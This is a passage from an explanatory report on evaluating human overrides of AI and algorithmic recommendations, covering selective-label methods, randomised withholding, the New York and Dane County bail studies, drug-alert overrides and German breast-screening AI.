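An analyst can also fill in (impute) the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes are known. If the 50 detained people match the 650 released ones in the records, the obvious guess is that 10% of them, or 5, would have failed to appear. That is the break-even point, so the analyst would report a tie between the judge and the AI.

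Imputation is reliable only if people who look the same on paper have the same risk, whichever way the judge decided. But a good reviewer overrides the AI because of something that isn't on paper, such as a defendant saying in court that he won't be back. Imputation therefore assumes that reviewers have no such knowledge, even though the aim is to find out whether they add any.

Imputation can also fail when the reviewer knows nothing beyond what the data record. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often don't work even when the data record everything relevant. This can happen when reviewers never approve certain kinds of cases. If no judge has ever released someone with three missed hearings and a pending robbery charge, there are no outcomes from similar cases to use for the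 imputation.

One remedy uses the consistency of experts. If many decision-makers would all reject a case, the analyst assumes it would have had a bad outcome. That assumption is plausible when the experts are competent and judge independently. It fails when they share a prejudice or when they all see the same AI output. For example, ten underwriters who refuse the same applicant after reading the same "high risk" flag may only be following the flag.

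*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five methods of filling in missing outcomes in bail data and found that changing the method altered the models' predictions more than changing the type of model did. An evaluation that uses only one of these methods may therefore reflect the analyst's choice of method more than the judge's decisions.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* takes a more modest approach to the problem in medicine, where it can be severe. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, for example, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. The study uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it compares the model's predictions with experts' guesses about what would have happened. This lets readers see which results depend on guesses, but experts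 who share the treating doctors' pessimism will tend to confirm it.

### Reweighting and random approvals

An analyst can give known outcomes more weight instead of filling in the missing ones. If an approved case had a one-in-two chance of approval, the analyst counts it twice, once for itself and once for a similar case that the organisation refused. The general rule, inverse probability weighting, weights each observed case by 1 divided by its probability of being observed.

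Reweighting works well if the organisation sets the probabilities itself and logs them. Suppose a lender approves every application above a certain score, a random half of those in a borderline band and a random one in twenty of those below it. Approved applications from the three bands get weights of 1, 2 and 20. If the lender approves 40 applications from the lowest band and 6 default, they represent 800 applications and 120 defaults. One more default would raise the estimated number of defaults by 20, so estimates are imprecise when the probability of approval is small. If that probability is zero, the lender has no outcomes from that band to reweight.

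Logs don't record how likely a human was to make a given decision. An analyst has to estimate an underwriter's chance of approving a file, for example, from how often underwriters approved similar-looking files. This relies on the same assumption as imputation, that among similar-looking files the underwriter's choice is unrelated to the risk. According to the prognosis study, such assumptions are difficult to justify when the outcomes that get recorded depend on the same judgements the model is meant to support, and perhaps also on bedside details that nobody wrote down.

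A lender can estimate how refused applicants would have repaid by approving some of them by lottery. Suppose underwriters refuse 2,000 applicants whom the AI would have approved, and the lender lends to a random 100 of them. If 12 default, the best estimate of the default rate for all 2,000 is 12%, and the true rate is probably between about 6% and 20%. If the lender makes money only if fewer than 5% default, the underwriters were right to refuse these applicants as a group. The test costs the lender 12 bad loans, and it works without knowing why the underwriters refused anyone.

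The lottery has to come after the underwriter's decision, and nobody can be allowed to remove cases from it. If a manager takes out the 20 applicants who look worst, the sample will make the AI look better than it is. The approved applicants also need the same terms and treatment as other borrowers.

Ethics is a bigger constraint. Few courts would release a random selection of people whom a judge considers dangerous, and few hospitals would send home patients whom a doctor wants to admit. But when the decision is whether to do a harmless test, a hospital can easily test a few randomly chosen patients whom doctors would have skipped. An organisation can also limit the randomisation to borderline cases, as long as it draws conclusions only about those.

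### New York's judges against an algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known application of these methods, tests whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City's judges. Its data cover arrests from 2008 to 2013, of which 758,027 led to a release decision. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict which defendants would commit a "crime" if released. In their results, "crime" mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York asked its judges to consider.

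The model could learn only from released defendants, so the researchers had to work around selective labels. The city assigned judges to cases almost at random, which let them sort judges by leniency and use contraction. If strict judges were good at spotting risk, the extra defendants they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges would release. The researchers instead concluded that judges at every level of strictness misread the recorded information.

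They then simulated what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions. It could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. A city could choose either, or some of each. If judges jail 28 of every 100 defendants, the second option could reduce that to about 16.

The contraction results are more reliable than the simulation, because the simulated algorithm releases some people whom judges jailed, and what they would have done had to be imputed. But the gains are large enough to leave a lot of room for error, and random assignment makes the study far more convincing than a comparison on released defendants alone.

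The study is less informative about overrides because the judges never saw this algorithm. It compares decisions made by judges alone with decisions made by the algorithm alone. A judge who saw the algorithm's prediction might have followed it in most cases and overridden it only with good reason. The result also doesn't carry over to other algorithms. In the Dane County trial, a simpler risk score applied alone would have made more errors than the judge did.

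### What if the judge has other aims?

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a reviewer may care about things the outcome measure leaves out. A judge may detain a man because he has threatened his wife, not because he might miss a hearing, and may release a woman who is likely to miss one because she has a baby at home. An analyst who counts only missed hearings would record both overrides as harmful. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoffs bias.

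The researchers replied partly by measuring more outcomes. The algorithm's gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime, and it could achieve them while reducing racial disparities in jailing. So judges who cared about violence or racial equality could have done better on both by following the algorithm. This is a good answer for the aims the researchers measured, but a critic can always name another aim. Another reply is that judges in New York were supposed to consider only the risk of failing to appear, so a judge who detained people for other reasons was arguably not doing the assigned job.

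Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, takes the objection more seriously. He points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, which assumes that the judges share the same aims and have equally good private information. He tests each judge separately, allows their aims and private information to differ, and looks for what UChicago Crime Lab (2024) calls a systematic prediction mistake, a pattern of decisions that comes from misjudging risk rather than from the judge's own preferences.

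The test assumes that a sensible judge releases defendants whose risk is below some threshold and detains the rest. The threshold can be anywhere, depending on how much the judge dislikes needless detention, and the judge can use any private information to assess risk. In every group of defendants, the average risk must then be below the threshold for those released and above it for those detained. So no group of released defendants should have a higher failure rate than any group of detained defendants would have had. If one does, the judge has misranked them and could have had fewer failures while detaining the same number of people.

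Of the 1,000 defendants from the start of this section, the judge released 100 against the AI's advice, and 30% of them failed to appear. The judge also detained 50 whom the AI would have released, and comparison with the lenient judge showed that at most 17 of them, or 34%, would have failed to appear. Since 30% is below 34%, the judge may have ranked everyone correctly. If 40 of the 100 had failed to appear, no threshold could have explained the decisions, and the judge should have released some of the 50 and detained some of the 100 instead.

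The test allows for different aims by comparing only people who share the features that might affect those aims. If judges may be more lenient with young people, for example, the analyst compares young defendants only with each other. Within each group, the threshold has to be the same for everyone.

Rambachan also proves that nobody can detect such mistakes without assumptions of this kind. If every recorded feature might affect the judge's aims, any pattern of decisions can be justified by some set of preferences, as long as detained people could have been at least as risky as similar released people. The same is true if the missing outcomes could be anything, because the judge might have known exactly who would fail. An organisation that wants to evaluate its reviewers therefore has to decide which aims they may pursue and set bounds on the missing outcomes. Rambachan suggests basing the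 list of aims on previous research or on law and social norms, or trying several lists and reporting how the results change.

He applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. He divided defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' releases, and used differences in leniency between judges to bound the failure rates of detained defendants. His checks supported near-random assignment overall, though not among young Black defendants. After correcting for running many tests, he found that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes if their aims could depend on race and age, and at least 32% did if their aims could depend on race and the seriousness of the charge.

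Twenty per cent is only five of the 25 judges, and the busiest judges may not be typical. But the figure is a minimum, because the test can miss many of a judge's mistakes. All the worst misrankings involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. These judges acted as if very safe and very risky defendants were more alike than they were.

The objection still holds when a judge's aims depend on something unrecorded. Rambachan's model lets judges use unrecorded information to predict whether someone will appear in court, but their aims can depend only on recorded features. A judge who releases a woman because of her baby therefore still looks mistaken if the file doesn't mention the baby. A reason field in the pre-override record would help, since an analyst could compare parents of young children with each other. It wouldn't help much if reviewers could write down any reason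 they liked, because almost any decision would be defensible.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made systematic mistakes. He scored each option by its missed hearings and needless detentions, assuming the worst about unobserved outcomes. Replacing these judges in every case improved the worst-case score for most ways of weighing the two harms, but made it up to 25% worse when a needless detention counted for between 0.3 and 0.8 of a missed hearing. Replacing them only in the lowest and highest risk bands never made the score worse and improved it by up to 20%. In the middle bands, where he had found no clear mistakes, the judges may have had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

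## What would the human have decided without the AI?

At a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner had to decide whether to demand cash bail from a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed a court date. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended release without a deposit. The commissioner called the case a "close call" and followed the recommendation, PBS Wisconsin reported. A log of the hearing would record "recommended release, released", but not whether he would have released the man without the recommendation.

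When a reviewer agrees with the AI, an ordinary log doesn't show whether they would have made the same decision without it, and overrides aren't much clearer. Suppose an underwriter would have lent £12,000 unaided, sees that the AI recommends £6,000, and settles on £9,000. The log shows a £3,000 override, but not that the AI's recommendation lowered the underwriter's figure by £3,000. A reviewer who distrusts the AI may even reject a decision they would have made themselves.

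*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that analysts can rerun an AI on old cases but can't do the same with a person. Once a loan officer has decided an application with the AI's help, analysts can no longer observe how that officer would have decided it without the AI. Asking the officer afterwards doesn't work well, because the officer remembers the AI's output. A statistical model of the officer's habits would miss anything the officer noticed but nobody recorded.

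Organisations can collect unaided decisions in five main ways.

| Method | Where the unaided decisions come from | Does the same person decide the same case both ways? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-first record | The reviewer's first answer, before the output appears | Yes |
| Silent running | All cases before launch | No |
| Seeded cases | Planted cases with known answers, shown without the output | No |
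| Randomised withholding | A random share of live cases | No |
| Staggered introduction | Reviewers who don't have the AI yet | No |

### Asking for the human's answer first

In a human-first workflow, the reviewer enters a judgement and the system locks it before showing the AI output. The reviewer can still change their mind, and the record keeps both answers. Unlike the other methods, this lets an analyst see which individual decisions changed.

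Comparing average decisions with and without an AI can hide much of its influence. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, 17 evaluators made radiotherapy decisions for patients with lung or liver cancer, first unaided and then with an AI's advice. Most statistical tests found no significant difference between the unaided and aided decisions, but the evaluators changed 41 of 72 lung cancer decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver cancer decisions (47%). Two evaluators changed none of their decisions, and at least one changed all of them. The tests compared only eight or nine decisions at a time, so they could easily have missed an effect, but increases and decreases in dose may also have cancelled out.

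Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who look at a difficult case twice sometimes change their minds without any new information. To find out how often this happens, a study needs a group that looks at the same cases twice without seeing an AI output.

A bigger weakness is that committing to a first answer can change the second. A doctor who has just written "no tumour" may defend that answer against an AI that says otherwise. Or the doctor may be better at spotting the AI's mistakes after studying the scan properly. In both cases the final decision differs from the one the doctor would have made if the AI output had been on the screen from the start. If a hospital tests its AI with a human-first workflow and then drops the first step to save time, the workflow it tested is different from the one it uses.

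The first answer may also be a poor guide to unaided work. A reviewer who knows that the AI's answer will appear in seconds might not try very hard. A hospital can test whether answering first changes the final decision by requiring a first answer in a random half of cases and comparing final decisions between the halves. To check for carelessness, it can compare the first answers with decisions in cases where no AI output ever appears.

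### Running the AI silently before launch

Before launch, an organisation can run the AI on live cases and store its outputs without showing them to anyone. Reviewers decide as they always have. This produces human and AI decisions on the same cases, and the AI can't have influenced the humans. It is cheap and raises few ethical problems, since nobody's treatment changes.

Humans don't see the AI's output during silent running, so it can't show how they will react to that output. It also ends at launch, and the baseline gradually becomes outdated. If radiologists missed 12% of tumours during silent running and miss 9% two years later with the AI, the AI may have helped, but the hospital may also have bought better scanners or started seeing different patients. Silent running is most useful when another method follows it. The organisation also has to keep the output for each case, because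 a single accuracy figure in a launch report is not enough for later comparisons.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airport security is the established example of seeding. Software inserts a fake image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Because the right answer is known in advance, the system can record whether the screener caught the fake, and it then tells the screener that the image was inserted.

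An organisation can measure the AI's influence by giving similar planted cases to different reviewers, some with no AI output, some with a correct one and some with a wrong one. The difference in their answers shows how much the output helps or misleads them.

Known answers also allow an analyst to separate skill from caution. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a theme was present. The researchers randomly gave them one of four kinds of AI support or none, and measured two quantities:

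sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H is the share of real targets a person reports, F is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose screeners without AI catch 84% of planted weapons and wrongly stop 16% of harmless bags. Their sensitivity is about 2 and their criterion is 0. With an AI, they catch 69% and wrongly stop 7%. Their sensitivity is still about 2, but their criterion has risen to about 0.5, so they are more reluctant to stop a bag. The AI has made them miss nearly twice as many weapons, even though they can still tell weapons from harmless items about as well as before.

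Face matching suits this approach too, because researchers know which pairs of photographs show the same person. In the earlier studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI help were never more accurate than the AI alone.

The main problem with seeded cases is that they may not resemble real ones. A screener's score on 200 stock images of guns is weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar explosive. Screeners may learn to recognise the inserted images. Planting also makes threats more common than in ordinary screening, and people tend to search better when they expect to find something, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

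Seeding also works badly for predictions. A fake loan application has no true outcome, because no borrower exists who could repay or default. A lender could plant old applications with known outcomes, but only approved applications have them, which brings back the selective labels problem.

### Hiding the output at random

With randomised withholding, the system computes and stores the AI output for every case but shows it to the reviewer only in a randomly selected subset. The two groups of cases otherwise differ only by chance, so any systematic difference between the decisions comes from seeing the output. The cases are real, and reviewers decide each one only once.

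The method needs many cases. Suppose the AI reduces the error rate from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an organisation needs about 3,200 cases in which the reviewer sees the AI's output and 3,200 in which the reviewer doesn't. If it hides the output in only one case in twenty, it needs about 37,000 cases in total, including about 1,800 with the output hidden. A small clinic will never have that many cases, though a large lender can collect them in months.

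Some reviewers will object that hiding a useful output is unfair to the people affected by the decision. This objection is strong if there is already good evidence that the output helps, but most organisations that raise it don't have such evidence.

A less obvious problem is that a reviewer who has worked with an AI for a year no longer behaves like one who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which are easiest to understand with invented numbers.

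| Reviewer's situation | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never had the AI | 100 |
| Sees the AI output for the first time | 80 |
| Sees it after a year of regular use | 90 |
| Loses it after a year of regular use | 115 |

The immediate effect is 20 fewer errors. The habituation effect is 10 more errors, perhaps because reviewers stop checking. The global effect is the sum of the two, or 10 fewer errors than if the organisation had never introduced the AI. The skilling effect is the effect of past AI use on unaided work, which here is 15 more errors.

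If the organisation now hides the output in one case in twenty, it will be testing reviewers who have seen the AI on nearly every past case. It will find roughly 90 errors per 1,000 cases with the AI and 115 without it. The AI will appear to prevent 25 errors per 1,000, although introducing it prevented only 10. If reviewers instead learn from the AI and get better at working without it, hiding the output will make the AI look less useful than it is.

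Randomised withholding is still a good way to answer the narrower question of what would happen if the AI were unavailable today. A manager planning for a system failure needs that figure, but judging whether buying the AI was a good idea requires a different one.

### Introducing the AI in stages

A staggered introduction randomises when reviewers or offices get the AI, instead of randomising cases. Some get it in January, others in April or July, and analysts compare reviewers with and without it in the same month. Reviewers still waiting have not used the AI, so their decisions are fully unaided.

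Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version, the stepped double wedge. Some reviewers have the AI throughout, some never have it, some start at randomly chosen times, and some begin with it and lose it at randomly chosen times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects, but less precisely, because it splits the reviewers into many small groups. Giving the AI to a random half of reviewers can measure the global effect more efficiently, though it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. A department with six radiologists is too small for either design.

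The double wedge also assumes that reviewers don't affect each other and that the AI stays the same during the trial. These assumptions can fail because colleagues who share an office discuss the AI's outputs and suppliers issue updates. Once everyone has the AI, there are no unaided decisions left to collect.

Many organisations already introduce software in stages, and drawing lots for the order takes almost no extra effort. If the keenest department volunteers to go first, nobody can separate the effect of its enthusiasm from the effect of the AI.

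### Why one comparison needs no guesswork

Unaided decisions don't solve the selective labels problem, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly withholding the AI's output avoids much of it.

| Symbol | Meaning in the bail trial |
|---|---|
| A | The AI output: 1 for cash bail, 0 for release without a deposit |
| Z | Whether the judge sees it: 1 for shown, 0 for hidden |
| D(1), D(0) | What the judge would decide with the output shown or hidden: 1 for cash bail, 0 for release |
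| Y(1), Y(0) | What the person would do under cash bail or after release: 1 for misconduct, 0 for none |

The number in brackets is the value of Z for decisions and the value of D for outcomes. Whether a decision was right depends only on Y(0), so the two possible errors are releasing someone wrongly and imposing bail needlessly.

The method relies on three assumptions about the experiment. First, whether the judge sees the recommendation is random, at least among cases with the same recorded features, and in every case the judge could have been shown it or not. Second, seeing the recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. (This would fail if the judge told a defendant that the computer had rated him dangerous, and he behaved differently as a result.) Third, a judge's decision in one case doesn't depend on whether earlier cases came with a recommendation. Wang and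 Baiocchi question this third assumption.

Suppose judges hear 1,000 cases with the recommendation hidden and 1,000 with it shown.

| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Wrong releases fell from 150 to 130. But nobody knows how many of the 250 people in each cash bail group would have behaved well without cash bail, so the full error rate can't be calculated for either column.

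The difference between the error rates can still be calculated. Everyone who would have behaved well if released was either correctly released or needlessly given bail. The lottery made the two groups alike, so each contains the same number of such people, apart from chance. If that number is 700, needless bail fell from 100 (700 − 600) to 80 (700 − 620). If it is 800, needless bail fell from 200 to 180. The drop is 20 whatever the number is. The recommendation therefore prevented 40 errors per 1,000 cases, 20 of each kind.

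In symbols, p01 is the share of cases with needless bail, p00 the share of correct releases and p10 the share of wrong releases. Random assignment means that

p01(D(1)) + p00(D(1)) = p01(D(0)) + p00(D(0))

because both sides equal the share of people who would behave well if released. Rearranging gives

p01(D(1)) − p01(D(0)) = p00(D(0)) − p00(D(1))

Only the right-hand side is observable, but that is enough. (The published article has the sign of the right-hand side wrong in one line of its text, though its theorem is correct.) If a needless bail decision is ℓ times as bad as a wrong release, the total harm from errors is p10 + ℓ × p01, and showing the recommendation changes it by

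[p10(D(1)) − p10(D(0))] − ℓ × [p00(D(1)) − p00(D(0))]

D'Amour notes that this combines two figures many organisations already track, the approval rate and the rate of bad outcomes among all cases. The change in harm is (1 + ℓ) times the change in wrong releases, minus ℓ times the change in the release rate. Here the release rate stayed at 75% and wrong releases fell by 2 percentage points, so with ℓ = 1 the harm falls by 4 points, as before.

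These formulas don't use the AI output. A court could learn whether recommendations help its judges by recording only whether the judge saw one in each case, what the judge decided and what happened next. The court needs the outputs, including those nobody saw, to work out how the AI would have done alone.

### Why AI-alone can only be bounded

The cancellation doesn't help with decisions made by the AI alone. The AI never decides a case in this trial, so there is no group of defendants in which everyone the AI would have released was released.

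If an analyst uses only one group of cases, the range of possible differences between the AI's and the judge's harm has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × share of cases where the AI recommends release and the judge sets bail

With ℓ = 1, each such case widens the range by two errors.

Using both groups narrows the range. Of every 100 people whom the AI would release, judges release 70 when its recommendation is hidden, of whom 60 behave well and 10 commit a crime. When the recommendation is shown, they release 69, of whom 55 behave well and 14 commit a crime. Since the groups are alike, at least 60 of every 100 would behave well if released, and at least 14 would commit a crime. That leaves 26 unknown, compared with 30 or 31 using either group alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that narrowing the range further requires extra assumptions.

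Analysts can use the same data to assess systems that didn't exist during the trial, as long as they can compute what those systems would have recommended.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a lottery determined whether commissioners in Dane County received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at a person's first hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In 943 of those arrests, the commissioner didn't see the recommendation.

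| Recommendation hidden | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

In the other 948 cases, the judge saw it.

| Recommendation shown | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge sets cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

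Judges agreed with the PSA in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when they saw it. The rise of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The first table shows that most of the agreement would have happened anyway, because judges who had never seen the recommendation departed from it only slightly more often than those who had. An ordinary log would contain only the second table, in which judges followed the recommendation three times out of four. A critic could then mistake the agreement for proof that judges defer to a formula, and the county could mistake the overrides for proof that they think for themselves.

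The second table also doesn't show how the PSA changed decisions. Showing it to judges raised the share of people released from 85% to 89% when it recommended release, and cut that share from 57% to 48% when it recommended bail. These shifts offset each other almost exactly, and judges released 705 people in each group, with and without the PSA. Someone who compared only the overall release rates would have concluded that the PSA had no influence.

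There is no sign that the recommendations improved decisions. For new crimes, Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that showing the PSA raised the share of cases with a wrong release by 1.9 percentage points, while the release rate fell by 0.4 points. By the formula above, errors rose by 2 × 1.9 + 0.4, or 4.2 points. An estimate that adjusts for the defendants' characteristics is also 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.6.

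This difference is not statistically significant, but the article's description of the error rate as unchanged is a little too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 fewer errors per 100 cases to 11 more, so the PSA may have had no effect or made decisions noticeably worse. A large improvement is unlikely. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyzed cases where the PSA recommended bail separately from those where it recommended release, and found no clear evidence that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it correctly.

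**Would the PSA have done better alone?** Probably not. Judges set bail against its advice in 9.4% of cases when they couldn't see the recommendation and in 7.4% when they could. Either group alone would give a range about 19 or 15 points wide, and combining them reduces this to about 12. Compared with the unaided judge, Shin finds that the PSA alone would have led to:

- between 6.7 and 12.7 more cases of needless bail per 100
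- between 4.0 fewer and 2.0 more wrong releases per 100

That adds up to between 2.7 and about 14.7 more errors per 100 cases. The increase in needless bail is well supported after allowing for chance. The increase in total errors is significant for non-white arrestees but not for all arrestees combined. The comparison with judges who saw the recommendation is inconclusive, because the range runs from 1.6 fewer total errors per 100 cases to about 10.4 more.

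The answer also depends on how bad needless bail is. In the published article, the unaided judge is clearly better than the PSA if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that, the evidence is ambiguous. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA was clearly better. An earlier version, from 2024, gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime. Violent crime followed only 5% of these arrests, so a harsh rule would require bail needlessly in many cases and prevent very few violent crimes.

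The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open-weight language model, to decide each case from the facts used by the PSA. It too was harsher than the judges, and would have set needless bail substantially more often. Llama 3 is old, and a current model might do much better. The data are public, so anyone can test one on the same cases.

They then looked for kinds of cases in which judges should see the PSA. The best rule they found would show it only for people flagged for violence who also had fairly high scores for missed hearings and new crime. Even this rule would reduce errors by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

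These results are interim, and Shin writes that the team uses them to illustrate the method, not to draw substantive conclusions. An earlier analysis of the trial found no evidence that the recommendation in one case affected decisions in later cases, but Wang and Baiocchi note that its test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

The assumption that the PSA affected outcomes only through bail is also questionable, though Ben-Michael and colleagues say the design guarantees it. The PSA's recommendation also covered supervision, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report. If seeing the PSA led a commissioner to order closer monitoring of someone released without bail, that person might behave better even though the bail decision was the same. The analysis treats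 release with and without closer monitoring as identical. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also saw the PSA, so the trial measures its effect on the whole hearing, including what the lawyers argued.

The final report used simpler comparisons and reached a similar conclusion. Among people with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6, commissioners released 45% without a deposit when they saw the PSA and 58% when they didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

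This comparison of crime rates is easy to understand, but it doesn't count needless bail. If a tool led a court to jail everyone, new crimes would fall and the tool would look like a success. The final report partly deals with this by also counting days in jail.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the lack of an effect. The PSA may not predict risk well in Dane County, since people with high scores for missed hearings missed only slightly more of them. Bail may also have little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released without a deposit but not if they had to post one, such as a low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect recommendation could have prevented very little crime, though it could still have spared people needless bail.

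The county ended randomization four years before the final report. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. After that date, those defendants' hearings could provide data only for the second table.

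## Which medical deployments keep the AI's reading, and what have they shown?

Radiology departments can assemble a record of the AI's output before human override more easily than courts can. An imaging AI produces a digital result for each scan and a radiologist later signs a report on it, so the hospital has both unless it deletes one. Hospital prescribing software logs whether doctors followed or dismissed its warnings. Some breast-screening programmes also store the radiologist's initial reading before the AI prompts them to look again.

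| | Radiology registry (Assess-AI) | Drug-alert log | German screening study (PRAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | Yes | Only when the system warns | Yes, even for scans read without the AI |
| Human's first reading | No | Yes, the order the doctor entered | Yes, for scans the AI finds highly suspicious |
| Final decision | Signed report | Order kept, changed or cancelled | Recall for more tests, or not |
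| Outcome | None, the report stands in for it | Only if someone reads the chart | Biopsy results for some women |

### AI results beside signed reports

The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that monitors imaging AI in everyday use. According to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit scan details, the AI result, patient demographics and the radiologist's report text. A large language model extracts the finding from the report, such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding inside the skull. The registry then calculates how often the AI and the report agree, and compares the hospital with similar ones and with national figures. The College's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists a dozen uses that the registry covers, from collapsed lungs to bone age.

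The college calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because the language model can make mistakes. Even a small error rate can inflate the count of disagreements. Suppose a hospital submits 10,000 scans, its radiologists disagree with the AI on 300 of them, and the language model misreads 1% of reports. The registry would count about 394 disagreements, and roughly a quarter of them would come from misread reports.

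The bigger problem is that the report is itself the decision the hospital needs to check. If the AI flags a bleed and the report rules one out, the radiologist may have dismissed a false alarm or missed a real bleed. Anyone who treats the report as the truth makes every override correct by definition. The registry can usefully show that an AI's readings differ from radiologists' reports more often after a software update, but agreement rates can't show that the radiologists were wrong.

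As with VioGén, the Spanish police system, high agreement could also mean that people are copying the AI.

Hospitals can investigate the disagreements with a tool that the college provides. If they reread those scans or look up what happened to the patients, they can start to tell which overrides corrected the AI and which were harmful. They would also need to check a sample of the agreements, because the registry counts a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed as a success.

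### Drug warnings that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software can check it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. The warning appears after the doctor has entered the order, so the log records the doctor's choice before the warning without anyone having to design it that way. Most of these systems follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, but the same question about overrides applies.

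Researchers judge whether an override was right through chart review, in which clinicians read the patient's record and apply written criteria. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 52.6%. Reviewers rated 53% of the overrides they checked as appropriate. If wrongly overriding an alert is as bad as wrongly obeying one, the doctors did little better than if they had obeyed every alert.

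Approval rates varied widely around the average, though. Reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of alerts about kidney function. A hospital could use these figures, but not its overall override rate, to decide to drop many of its allergy alerts and make its kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

Chart reviewers can also be wrong, and may judge a doctor too harshly if they know the patient was later harmed, so it helps to check their verdicts against outcomes. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong et al., 2018), two reviewers assessed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers' verdicts evidently reflected a real difference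 between the overrides, although a reasonable override can still end badly.

Alert logs contain an entry only when the software warns, so they omit dangerous prescriptions that trigger no alert. Chart review of overrides can't recover these cases. Researchers can use the logs to study how well doctors handle the system's false alarms, but not how well they catch its misses.

### The safety net in German breast screening

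Germany invites women aged 50 to 69 to regular mammograms. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study tested a commercial system made by Vara, a German company whose staff were among the researchers.

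The AI scored every examination. It tagged 57% as "normal", a label visible in the radiologist's worklist, classed about 1.5% as "highly suspicious", and left the rest unclassified. The radiologist did not see the "highly suspicious" classification at first. A warning, called the safety net, appeared only if they judged such an examination unsuspicious. It marked the suspect region and prompted them to accept or reject the AI's suggestion.

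Routine work produces this human-first record, and it adds no time to the radiologist's work on the other 98.5% of examinations. The first reading is much closer to an independent one than anything in an ordinary log, although it isn't completely unaided, because the radiologist can see that the examination has no "normal" tag.

At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women. Their examinations passed through the safety net as follows.

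| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of all |
| Radiologist had called it unsuspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists changed their reading after just under half of the warnings, and about one change in five led to a cancer diagnosis. These 204 cancers were 12% of all those found in the AI group. Of the 204, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Another 337 women came back for tests that found no cancer.

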